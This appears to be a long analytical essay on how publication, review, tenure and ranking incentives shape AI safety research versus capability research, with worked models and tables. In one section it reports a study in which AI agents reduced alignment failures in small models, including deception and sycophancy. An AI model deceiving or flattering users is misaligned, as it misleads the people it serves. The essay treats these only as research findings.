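Abstracts in human-computer interaction, computational biology and the ethics of computing were more likely to mention openness, which here includes sharing data and collaborating, and less likely to mention novelty or efficiency. This matters for interdisciplinary safety work because a researcher who follows the conventions of one of these fields may leave out what a machine-learning reviewer expects. Jiang and colleagues had one category for fairness, privacy and ethics and another for effects on society, but none for safety, so their survey can't show whether safety became more prominent.

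Both studies record what authors wrote, and authors write partly to please reviewers, so the studies are decent evidence of what researchers believe reviewers want. Finding out what reviewers reward would require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones of similar quality.

### Whether safety has a right answer

Lotfi and colleagues distinguish questions with a fixed answer, such as who won a game of Go, from standards that people have to settle by argument. This difference is a deeper reason why capability is easier to score. It can be hard for people to agree on such standards, and researchers have proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once under ordinary conditions. Lotfi and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that engineers can't build the technical system first and add the values later, because technical choices and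 value choices affect each other.

Once people agree on what safety means, they can state the definition precisely and test for it, so safety is not a matter of taste. But researchers used to benchmarks may skip the agreement. Someone publishes a convenient test, others report scores on it, and soon everyone is improving at whatever the test measures.

Training on human feedback caught on because researchers could check whether people preferred the new answers. Lotfi and colleagues accept the obvious objection that safety needs more measurement, but they oppose using a score as the main way to choose between papers before anyone has shown that it tracks the real goal.

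The distinction between problems with fixed answers and those without is useful, but it only partly matches the one between capability and safety. Some safety problems have answers as fixed as the score in a game of Go. If a sticker makes a car's camera read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the camera is wrong, whatever anyone's values. Anyone with the correct answers can also check whether a system is well calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Meanwhile, plenty of capability work has no fixed answer, such as summarizing a novel, where which summary is better depends on the reader.

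Clear scores seem to help a safety subject grow, but reviewers have also accepted a great deal of work without them. Research on adversarial examples such as the doctored stop sign, where the score is how often the attack fails, grew early and became the largest cluster in Toner and Acharya's count. Yet the largest safety subject at the main conferences from 2019 to 2026 was interpretability, with 657 papers, although Lotfi and colleagues say that the field lacks an agreed account of its goals. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which produce scores by design, had 55 papers.

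### When a safety score mostly measures capability

Suppose a safety benchmark does exist, and scores on it rise every year. Researchers may be making systems safer, or systems may be becoming more capable and the benchmark rewards capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-step method for distinguishing these explanations.

First, they collected language models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread.

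They then looked for the single weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component, or PC₁. Each model's capability score is its row of results combined with these weights:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For the 26 chat models in the study, this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the twelve benchmarks, so a model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on the others.

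Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and again by safety benchmark score, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if the more capable models tend to be less safe. They called anything under 40% low.

Scores on two popular alignment tests were highly correlated with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The correlations with computing power used in training were nearly the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. So a company could raise its "alignment" scores on these tests by training a bigger model.

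MT-Bench is close to being a capability test, with a 78.7% correlation with the combined capability score. The combined score captures 70.8% of the variation, so a typical capability benchmark should correlate with it at roughly the square root of 0.708, or 84%. Chatbot Arena is some way below that, though still far above the 40% line. Ren and colleagues point out that the capability benchmarks correlate with each other at only 67.5% on average, but comparing MT-Bench with that figure makes it look a little too much like a capability test, because single tests agree better with a combined score than with each other.

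About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post.

| High correlation with capability | Relatively low correlation |
|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | Bias |
| Truthfulness | Resistance to attacks that adapt to the model |
| Supervising work that people can't easily check | Calibration, on some measures |
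| Resistance to a fixed set of attacks | |

A more capable model resists more attacks when the attacks are fixed in advance, but it loses most of that advantage when the attacker adapts. Benchmarks with fixed attacks are easier to run and to compare across papers, so researchers have a practical reason to prefer them, even though they are a weaker measure of safety.

The results have limits. A property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability. If bigger models tell fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, though the improvement would have come without safety research. The correlations also come from comparing different models, not from testing particular techniques, so a new training method could make a model more truthful without changing its capability, even if the two usually rise together. And the models date from 2024 or earlier, which is old for this field.

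Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that having benchmarks would be enough to help safety researchers. If a safety benchmark rewards general capability, a researcher can unintentionally publish a capability gain as safety progress, and the reviewer will see a higher score. Ren and colleagues also found that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks had this problem, so researchers had to measure it. NeurIPS accepted their paper in its datasets and benchmarks track, so the field was at least willing to publish the criticism.

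### Safety research with and without a score

Two studies from August 2026 suggest how much difference a good score makes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work as alignment researchers to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each failure had a benchmark, and the researchers measured a method's success by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. Raising a model from 60 to 80 out of 100, for example, would count as closing half the gap.

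The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The study also addresses several worries about safety benchmarks. The models kept their general capability, so the safety gains can't simply be capability gains. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and it held up in an audit where another system probed the model over several turns of conversation instead of repeating the original test.

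This is good evidence that safety research can move as fast as capability research when it has a clear target. But the researchers chose failures that others had already described and measured. For example, the agents did not have to notice that models flatter their users, decide that this was a fault, or find a way to count it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) covers the harder case, in which there is no score and someone has to judge whether a research idea is good. Experienced safety researchers compared pairs of proposals and chose the better one in each. They could discuss their disagreements and change their ratings, and the final test kept only the 92 pairs on which they held their judgements with strong confidence. The estimated agreement among humans was 77%, compared with 50% by chance. The AI model Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts 60% of the time.

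With only 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 correct answers, and random guessing would do at least that well roughly one time in 25. So Fable 5 had some judgement, but perhaps not much. The human figure is more relevant to peer review. The specialists had discussed the proposals and felt sure, yet the estimate still implies disagreement on nearly one pair in four. Conference reviewers often know less about the subject and may never discuss a paper at length.

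A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement worked out that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither the experts nor the model had enough time to form a considered opinion. The benchmark measures which proposals experts prefer, and nobody yet knows whether those proposals would have led to better research.

It is also unclear whether safety research is harder to judge than other research. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* tested AI models from 2025 on papers about AI in general and found their judgement unimpressive there too. Showing that safety proposals are at a special disadvantage would require the same experts to rate capability proposals under the same conditions and agree more often. But when two reviewers disagree about whether a capability idea is promising, they can fall back on the score.

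### How authors and reviewers adapt to each other

If reviewers rely on quick signals, authors will learn to supply them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, from November 2026, models this mathematically. The paper is about AI research in general and is mainly concerned with a flood of papers that AI systems can now produce easily. The model does not mention safety, but it describes the kind of trap that critics of the reward system have in mind.

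Each author in the model chooses between exploratory research, which may or may not impress anyone, and research designed to get accepted. Each reviewer chooses between checking a paper carefully and judging it by cheap signals. The model assigns a benefit of 1 to an accepted paper, a cost of 0.2 to exploratory work and a cost of 0.1 to acceptance-oriented work. With the acceptance rates below, an author can expect these payoffs:

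| | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory paper | 65% accepted, payoff 0.45 | 45% accepted, payoff 0.25 |
| Acceptance-oriented paper | 45% accepted, payoff 0.35 | 65% accepted, payoff 0.55 |

If y is the share of reviews that are quick, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work is −0.1 + 0.4y, which becomes positive once y passes one quarter. Authors start to switch to it while three quarters of reviews are still careful, because an acceptance-oriented paper takes less effort to write.

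Papers written mainly to get accepted add to reviewers' workload, which makes quick review more tempting. If x is the share of authors who write such papers, the advantage of quick review is −0.2 + 0.4x, so reviewers start switching to it once x passes one half. Authors and reviewers both gradually copy whichever approach benefits their own group more.

The community ends up in one of two stable states. In the first, authors explore and reviewers check. In the second, authors write for acceptance and reviewers skim, and nobody gains by changing alone because a careful reviewer does extra work for little reward and an exploratory author gets rejected. The outcome depends on where the community starts and whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. When both adapted at the same rate, 532 of 1,681 starting points led to the first state.

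Conferences accept 65% of submissions in both states, so counting publications would not reveal the difference. If an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39, a loss of 40%. If the acceptance-oriented paper is worth 1.2, the "bad" state is the better one. The model can't establish which is true, because these numbers were chosen to illustrate the mechanism and were not estimated from data.

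The model also assumes that there are only two kinds of author and two kinds of reviewer, and that careful reviewers prefer exploratory work. Its basic version doesn't limit the number of accepted papers, although real conferences do. When the modellers capped acceptances at 30% of submissions, careful review could survive, but about a quarter of authors still wrote for acceptance. When they removed the effect of authors on reviewers' workload, the trap disappeared in their tests.

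Applying the model to safety means assuming that safety papers are mostly exploratory and capability papers mostly acceptance-oriented. That assumption fits a doctoral student trying to define a new kind of failure, but it fits badly with a paper that raises the score on a well-known truthfulness test, which a hurried reviewer can judge as easily as any capability paper. The pressure in the model would therefore also push safety research towards problems that already have benchmarks.

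Some evidence for part of this mechanism comes from a 2016 experiment in which Kevin Boudreau and others randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. The proposals were not about AI safety, but a safety paper may face a similar penalty if both its problem and its test are unfamiliar.

The model also suggests that a reform may achieve nothing if it is too small or too brief. Rewarding careful reviewers works if the reward outweighs the time they save by skimming. The reward can be temporary, but it has to last until enough people have changed their habits for the improvement to sustain itself. In one simulation that started with 80% of authors writing for acceptance and 80% of reviewers skimming, the community returned to where it began if the reward ended before 43 units of the model's time.

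## How universities turn papers into jobs, promotion and rank

An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author in the model above. In a real career, its worth depends on hiring and promotion committees and, to some extent, on the rankings that universities watch.

### What committees look at

Computer scientists had to persuade their universities to take conference papers seriously, because most other sciences rely on journals. In 1999 the Computing Research Association (CRA), which now represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, argued against relying on journal papers alone in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. Computer scientists have mostly won that argument. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) describes selective conferences as the field's main venue, equal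 to journals or better, with acceptance rates that can be below 20%. Swarthmore's computer science department sends the CRA document to the college's tenure committee to explain how to judge conference papers, according to its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*.

Committees also read letters from outside experts. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025) recommends about three letters for hiring and four or five for promotion, because some universities now ask for so many that writing them has become a burden. A good letter can explain why an unusual paper matters, which ought to help safety researchers. But in *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who has chaired a department, warns that computer scientists tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, so readers have to infer the writer's actual opinion. He adds that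 many letters now seem to be AI-generated.

Amato and colleagues want committees to judge the quality and impact of a candidate's work instead of counting papers. They consider the venue a useful but inconclusive sign of quality, since good conferences publish some unimportant papers and good papers sometimes appear elsewhere. CRA has given similar advice since 2015, when Friedman and Schneider's *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* asked committees to emphasise a small number of high-quality publications. Yet Amato and colleagues say that counting has increased, because researchers now publish more than their peers may be able to read critically. They suspect that counting has contributed to incremental papers, plagiarism and rings of colluding reviewers. Fortnow quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count" and admits that computer scientists often count too. As chair, Fortnow asked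 each applicant to upload a single paper, but isn't sure that anyone always read it.

New professors also arrive with more research experience than they used to. In 2024, 33% of new assistant professors had held a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018, while the share hired straight from a PhD fell from 38% to 30%. A new PhD graduate with two papers that took a long time to produce may therefore compete with people who have had extra years to publish.

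CRA's criteria do not favor capability research over safety research. Amato and colleagues list engineering, empirical, methodological and theoretical contributions. They describe an engineering contribution as accomplishing something with a computational artifact that nobody could accomplish before, which is close to a definition of capability research. But a researcher who demonstrates a new failure in language models has made an empirical contribution, and one who works out how to test for it has made a methodological one. A department could promote either of them under this guidance.

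CRA can only advise. The broadest evidence on written rules comes from *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, Nature, 2025), which examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor. The policies come from universities and government agencies in 121 countries and cover all disciplines. Lim and colleagues recorded which of 30 criteria each policy contained, then gave more weight to countries with more researchers.

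| Criterion | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Research output of any kind | 97% |
| Teaching | 93% |
| Funding | 79% |
| Mentoring | 75% |
| Number of publications | 62% |
| Societal impact | 53% |
| Ethics and integrity | 34% |
| Collaboration | 33% |
| Citations | 27% |
| Interdisciplinarity | 20% |

Many policies, but far from all, consider publication counts, and more consider funding. Only about a quarter include citations, so the higher citation counts of safety articles would formally help a candidate only under those policies. A fifth of policies explicitly credit interdisciplinary work, and universities' own policies do so more often than national ones.

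Many policies also rely on judgement. In the Global North, which includes Europe and North America, 84% of policies used at least one quantitative measure of research and 83% used at least one qualitative one. Policies covering 11% of candidates explicitly warned against misusing publication metrics.

Lim and colleagues recorded only whether a criterion was present, not how much it counted or how committees applied it. A policy can list both societal impact and number of papers, and a committee can still decide by counting papers. They also obtained the documents through a network of young academics, not a random sample, and studied promotion to full professor, which usually comes years after tenure. The study is good evidence that universities have room to reward safety research, but it can't show whether they do.

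### How CSRankings scores a department

Universities are also judged by their papers. CSRankings, a website associated with the computer scientist Emery Berger, ranks computer science departments by their professors' publications at selective conferences. Its stated aim is to "count the right beans", and its *FAQ* presents it as an alternative to the US News ranking, which relies entirely on surveys of reputation.

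The calculation starts with papers of at least six pages at the chosen conferences. CSRankings splits the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a professor with three co-authors gets a quarter of a point. It adds up a department's points in each area of computer science, and then combines the areas with a geometric mean. If c₁ to c_N are the department's points in N areas, its score is:

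score = [(c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (c_N + 1)]^(1/N)

A hypothetical department with 9 points in machine learning and none in computer security would score √(10 × 1), or about 3.16, across those two areas. A tenth point in machine learning would raise this to 3.32, but a first point in security would raise it to 4.47. The formula therefore rewards a department for publishing in areas where it has done little. If AI ethics or governance were one of the areas, departments with no papers on it would have a strong reason to hire someone who works on it.

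In July 2026 CSRankings had 27 areas, none of them for safety, ethics or governance. Seven were under the heading "interdisciplinary", including computational biology, economics and robotics.

| Where a safety researcher might publish | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Yes |
| AAAI and IJCAI, general AI conferences | Yes |
| The four leading computer security conferences | Yes |
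| CHI, on how people use computers | Yes |
| FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency | No |
| AIES, on AI, ethics and society | No |
| SaTML, on secure and trustworthy machine learning | No |
| Nature, Science and PNAS | No |
| Law reviews and journals of philosophy or policy | No |

A safety paper at a main machine-learning conference therefore adds as much to a department's score as a capability paper there. Leaving other conferences out of the score mostly affects interdisciplinary safety work. The organisers of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) describe it as a computer science conference with a cross-disciplinary focus, but papers published there add nothing to the score.

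CSRankings leaves out Nature and Science because its data source, a public database called DBLP, doesn't index them. DBLP does list FAccT's proceedings, on its *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)* page, so CSRankings may leave out that conference because of its rules for new areas. At least 50 leading American research universities must have published at an area's top conferences in the past ten years, and every listed conference must be roughly as large, selective and influential as the others. These rules make the ranking harder to game, but a new subject has to grow large before it counts.

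Because co-authors split the credit, a paper by one professor and two students earns the department a third of a point. Adding a lawyer reduces that to a quarter, since no department in the ranking gets the lawyer's share. Adding another student or a company researcher would reduce it just as much, so the rule doesn't single out other disciplines. Adding a professor from the same department, though, wouldn't reduce it.

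CSRankings is meant mainly for prospective doctoral students, and its influence on hiring is hard to trace. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, which the department revised in April 2026, gives some indication of that influence. It lists 36 AI conferences and stars the 16 that CSRankings counts. The 36 don't include FAccT, AIES or SaTML. The list doesn't state what decisions it is for, but an assistant professor there could reasonably take the stars as advice on where to publish.

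*A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017) argues that people shape their careers and publications to suit rankings, and mentions acquaintances who moved their families across the country over a two-point difference in the US News table. These anecdotes are about US News, not CSRankings. A University at Buffalo page says CRA supports CSRankings because its data are good and open and its method is transparent and objective. That support is in some tension with CRA's advice to committees, since CSRankings counts papers without judging them individually. Counting may work better for a department of 60 professors, where good and bad luck partly cancel out, than for one person with four papers.

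### The economists' model of two tasks

Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of a worker with two tasks explains why rewarding people for what can be counted can change what they work on. A school that pays teachers for test scores, for example, gives them a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity, even if the school values both.

In a simplified version, the worker spends t₁ hours on the measurable task and t₂ on the other. The worker expects a reward of a for each hour on the first and b for each hour on the second, and bears a cost C that depends on the total hours worked:

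worker's gain = a·t₁ + b·t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An hour of work is equally hard for the worker on either task, so the worker puts every hour into the task with the higher reward and is willing to do both only if the rewards are equal. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, its reward is zero, and the worker will put all their effort into the first task if it has any positive reward.

In the fuller model, raising b is expensive because a poor measure partly reflects luck, and workers who dislike risk want extra pay if their income depends on luck. The employer may do better to keep b low and lower a as well, even though the first task is easy to measure. A flat salary can be best if the worker would put in reasonable effort without a bonus. The employer can also divide the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and someone else does the rest for a salary.

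A junior professor already has a flat salary, but tenure is a large bonus on top of it. A tenure committee can count papers in minutes but may need ten years to see the value of a difficult project. So the model predicts that junior professors will neglect slow research, whether it is a long mathematical proof or a study of chatbots and the law. It predicts a bias against safety research only to the extent that such work is slower or harder to judge than other research.

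The bonus largely disappears after tenure, so we would expect professors who care about neglected problems to turn to them then. Stuart Russell was already an established professor when he founded his centre at Berkeley, which fits this prediction, but one case is weak evidence. Comparing the same professors' papers before and after tenure would be a better test. The change might be small, because a tenured professor's students still need papers for their own job applications.

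Tenure committees also differ from the employer in the model because they don't follow a fixed formula and can use letters to reward good work that wouldn't show up in a count. The model applies best when nobody reads the letters carefully or the letter writers disagree, since the committee may then fall back on the count.

### An invented example

Suppose two assistant professors each have 60 months before their tenure reviews. One does capability projects that take four months each, and the other does interdisciplinary safety projects that take ten. Conferences accept a quarter of each professor's papers. These times and acceptance rates are invented, but the citation figures are the averages from ETO's first estimate, which are 16 for an AI article and 33 for a safety article.

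| | Capability | Interdisciplinary safety |
|---|---|---|
| Months per project | 4 | 10 |
| Projects in 60 months | 15 | 6 |
| Expected papers | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Citations per paper | 16 | 33 |
| Expected citations | 60 | 49.5 |
| Chance of no accepted paper | 1.3% | 17.8% |

The capability researcher publishes two and a half times as many papers but has only about a fifth more citations, so a committee would see a much larger gap if it counted papers than if it counted citations. The citation totals would be equal if the safety project took 8.25 months, or seven months using ETO's later average of 28 citations per safety article.

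The last row may matter most to someone choosing a project. With six attempts and a 25% chance of success on each, the probability of failing every time is 0.75⁶, or nearly 18%. With 15 attempts, it is 0.75¹⁵, or just over 1%. Someone who wanted to do safety research and didn't care about prestige might still avoid the longer projects because of that risk.

Researchers usually resubmit rejected papers, which the example ignores. If each paper can be submitted up to three times and revision takes no time, the probability of eventual acceptance rises to about 58%. The expected totals become 3.5 papers for the safety researcher and 8.7 for the other researcher. The ratio between them stays the same, but the safety researcher's chance of having no accepted papers drops to 0.6%.

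The example also leaves out grants, teaching and letters, and it ignores that professors run several projects at once, with students doing much of the work. Papers take years to collect citations, so those published in the last two years before a review will have few. ETO's safety average covers little policy research, so a paper written with a lawyer might get far fewer than 33 citations. Most importantly, the gap in the number of papers comes entirely from the assumption that one kind of project takes four months and the other ten.

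### Attempts to change what counts

Reformers have tried for more than a decade to make academic careers depend less on publication metrics. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks institutions not to use a journal's average citation rate in place of judging an article or its author. Computer scientists can violate the spirit of this recommendation by treating acceptance at a conference such as NeurIPS as proof that a paper is good.

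European funders and universities went further in 2022 with an agreement that led to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). Its signatories promise to rely mainly on expert judgement, with numbers in support, and to credit a wider range of contributions. They also promise not to use rankings of institutions to assess individual researchers. Some funders, including British and Dutch ones, have adopted narrative CVs, in which applicants describe their main contributions in prose instead of listing every publication. An applicant could use one to explain why a two-year project with a lawyer produced a single paper, or how a regulator used the paper.

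Lim and colleagues' figures suggest that formal policies have changed less than the reformers hoped. Of the policies they collected between 2016 and 2023, well after DORA, 92% still used at least one quantitative measure of research. However, the study doesn't compare institutions before and after they signed DORA, so it can't show how much DORA achieved. Its data are also too early to be a fair test of CoARA.

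Huiberts gives a more encouraging account in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*. On every hiring committee Huiberts served on, applicants attached three papers, which the committee used to judge the quality of their past work. Some members still counted papers or looked up conference rankings, but they quickly fell silent in embarrassment when reminded that the institution had signed DORA. Huiberts adds that the German and Dutch research funders judge applicants on a few attached publications, while the European Research Council allows ten. This is one person's experience, and only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for used the three-paper format. But it suggests how a declaration with no penalties can still work, by giving one committee member grounds to object.

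Enssib's *Tour d'horizon des politiques d'évaluation à travers le monde*, a French survey of assessment policies, summarises an evaluation of a rule that limited applicants to listing ten publications. Reviewers mostly liked the lighter workload, though some pointed out that a thorough assessment still takes time. Others wanted the full list back because they thought the limit could hurt certain applicants. The evaluation recommended more detailed advice on judging quality without the usual metrics. These findings describe the reviewers' experience and don't establish that the rule changed who got funded or helped anyone with slow or interdisciplinary work.

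CRA also supports a broader definition of output. Amato and colleagues would count software, datasets and benchmarks, as well as law briefs and museum exhibits from interdisciplinary projects. They also want committees to treat computer scientists on these projects as full partners, not just as the people who write the code. A law brief could help a safety researcher's tenure case if the department follows this advice and finds someone able to judge the brief. Penalties for interdisciplinary work can persist even where nobody counts papers.

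### Rules for a flood of AI-assisted papers

In 2026 a group of theoretical computer science faculty proposed a stricter limit because AI had made it much easier to prove theorems and write them up, which made a long list of papers weaker evidence of ability. They asked hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also asked committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example through a blackboard talk. Fortnow recommends the guidelines and asks why it took AI to make the field put quality first.

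A limit like this would help anyone who publishes slowly, though the proposal isn't a safety measure. In the invented example where each paper can be submitted up to three times, the capability researcher expects 8.7 papers and the safety researcher 3.5. If the committee considers at most three from each, the gap almost closes, to an expected 3.0 and 2.7. Without resubmission, the limit narrows the gap less, from 3.75 versus 1.5 to about 2.7 versus 1.5, because the safety researcher often has fewer than three papers to offer.

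The limit works only if someone reads the three papers. Fortnow suggests that AI could read applications more thoroughly than committees do and interview candidates about their part in the research, but he suspects that departments would feel queasy about it. Companies could wait to see what role AI will play in research before they hire, but university departments tend to fill a post while they have it because it may be gone the next year.

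STOC, a leading theory conference that CSRankings counts, has also changed its rules for 2027. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) describes the new rules. No author may appear on more than five submissions. Reviewers can see authors' names, which reverses a change STOC made in 2023, and every paper must be public before the deadline. One author of each paper must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Authors may use AI if they disclose any substantial use, and reviewers may use it if the authors consent.

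Fortnow, who also wrote that post, expects the video to discourage people from submitting papers they don't understand, but worries that it will disadvantage non-native English speakers. The limit of five could hurt students whose supervisor is on many papers, though it would rarely affect someone who finishes a project every ten months.

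## How money, computing power and company jobs steer university research

Hiring committees can judge only the projects that researchers had the resources to carry out and the candidates who apply. Many AI projects now need more computing power than a university owns, and many strong candidates take company jobs instead. Funders also influence the work by choosing which proposals to pay for.

### What four processors can do

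AI researchers do most of their computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple operations at once. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that a typical academic can use about four GPUs at a time. The figure comes from a survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The survey ran for three weeks in April 2024 and recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth. Most respondents were doctoral students, and 85% had no budget for renting processors from a cloud company. They relied on their universities' machines, and several complained about long waits. The figure is rough because the survey may have attracted people with a grievance and is more than two years old.

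Universities have far less computing power than leading AI companies. A leading model in 2025 needed more than 100,000 GPUs, at least 25,000 times as many as a research group with four. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, put companies' computing power at over 1,000 times that of universities. In the week that Princeton announced it would buy 300 H100s, then Nvidia's best GPU, Meta announced it would buy 350,000. The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, a university would need nearly 150 times its initial computing power by the end of a three-year grant to keep its place relative to the leaders.

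A rough calculation shows which projects this rules out. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a researcher has four A100 GPUs, which cost $19,000 each in 2024 and can each perform up to 310 trillion operations a second. Assume the GPUs reach 40% of that speed in practice and the researcher trains a model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while running a finished model needs about two.

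| Parameters | Training time | Memory to train | Memory to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3 days | 16 GB | 2 GB |
| 7 billion | 137 days | 112 GB | 14 GB |
| 70 billion | 38 years | 1,120 GB | 140 GB |

The four A100s have 320 GB of memory in total. With them, the researcher can train a small model in a few days and run a 70-billion-parameter model that someone else has trained, but cannot train one that size.

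This leaves room for a lot of safety research. If a developer has published a model's parameters, an academic can attack the model, test what it knows or study what happens inside it. Theory needs hardly any computing power. But the academic can't train several large models that differ in one respect, such as whether their training text described dangerous behaviour. Comparing such models would often be the cleanest way to find out where an unsafe behaviour comes from.

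Academics can also pay to send questions to a company's model over the internet. This is enough for many evaluations, but *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), points out that academics still can't access the models themselves, which limits the research. Some academics and their students use a company's own machines through joint projects and internships, but they can't always publish the results.

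Companies do some of their safety research on small models too, as Anthropic did in its study of ten alignment failures. One of the study's methods worked on a somewhat larger model, which is encouraging for academics, though leading models are probably much larger still.

Public money can narrow the gap. Klyman and colleagues say that Switzerland's national supercomputing centre has over 10,000 H100s available to academics. Researchers at two Swiss universities worked with the centre to build Apertus, a language model whose data and training process are public. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, recommend Apertus as an example to other countries, but note that it isn't meant to compete with the leading companies' models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), efforts to widen access are likely to help a good deal, but unlikely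 to do much to close the gap in AI research between those with computing power and those without.

Having more computing power may also bring a researcher more recognition. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that, in research on large, general-purpose models, the number of papers an institution published was correlated with its total processing speed, especially in companies, but not consistently with its number of GPUs. Institutions with more processing speed also tended to get more citations per paper, but well-equipped institutions attract well-known researchers, who would get cited anyway. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences.

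### Where new doctorates go

Universities have lost people as well as computing power to companies, although the trend has recently wavered. The American figures below for 2011 and 2022 come from *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence*, and the 2024 figures for the United States and Canada come from Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

| Year | New AI doctorates going to industry | Going to academia |
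|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| 2022 | 70.7% | 20.0% |
| 2024 | 62.75% | 31.59% |

The claim that 70% go to industry is therefore out of date, though it still circulates. Fortune (2025), for example, gave 70% for 2023.

The table suggests that most of the growth in new AI PhDs between 2022 and 2024 went to academia, if the figures for the two years are comparable. For every 100 new PhDs in 2022 there were 122 in 2024. The number going to industry rose from about 71 to 77, and the number going to academia rose from 20 to 39. Stanford HAI describes industry's share as flat over this period and also says that all the growth went to academia. Both can't be true, because if industry's share had stayed flat, it would have taken part of the growth.

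The academic revival may already be over. CRA's annual survey of North American departments covers all computing doctorates. In the 63 departments that reported every year, industry's share of graduates whose jobs were known fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. Across all the departments that answered in 2025, the jobs of more than a quarter of American graduates were unknown.

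### What an accepted paper is worth to a company

Companies recruit on much the same evidence as universities. ICLR makes this unusually easy to study because it publishes rejected submissions along with the reviewers' scores. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) follows 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. It weights the rejected authors so that, as a group, they match the accepted authors in review scores, demographics and past jobs. Any remaining difference between the groups' later careers should then come from the acceptance itself.

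Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The six are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, so a move to OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't count. The effect was strongest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance made men more likely to join one of the six companies and women more likely to get a tenure-track post.

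The critics focus on what universities reward, but students who write for ICLR are also competing for company jobs. They would still have a good reason to write conference papers if their computer science department stopped caring about them. Miserocchi and colleagues don't separate safety papers from capability papers, so their results don't show which kind helps more.

Miserocchi and colleagues also tracked what people published after they moved. Five years later, those who had joined one of the six companies were publishing about 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track posts, and 46% fewer AI papers. They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year this way, but they are cautious about the number because people hoping for an offer may publish more than usual just before they move. The estimate covers 24 AI conferences, and the main three accepted 6,619 papers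 in 2023, so the loss is modest. The students these people would have taught may be a bigger loss.

### Who leaves, and for how much

The best evidence on pay comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American government employment records. The top 1% of earners in industry made $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Top academic salaries rose only from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew about fivefold. Most researchers who leave universities get much less than the top industry salaries. On average, those who moved to industry for good earned 63% more than similar academics who changed universities. They also wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained more than six times as many patents.

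Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. These figures slightly overstate the role of companies because Akcigit and colleagues count every employer outside higher education as industry, so a researcher who left a university for a non-profit safety institute would count as working in industry.

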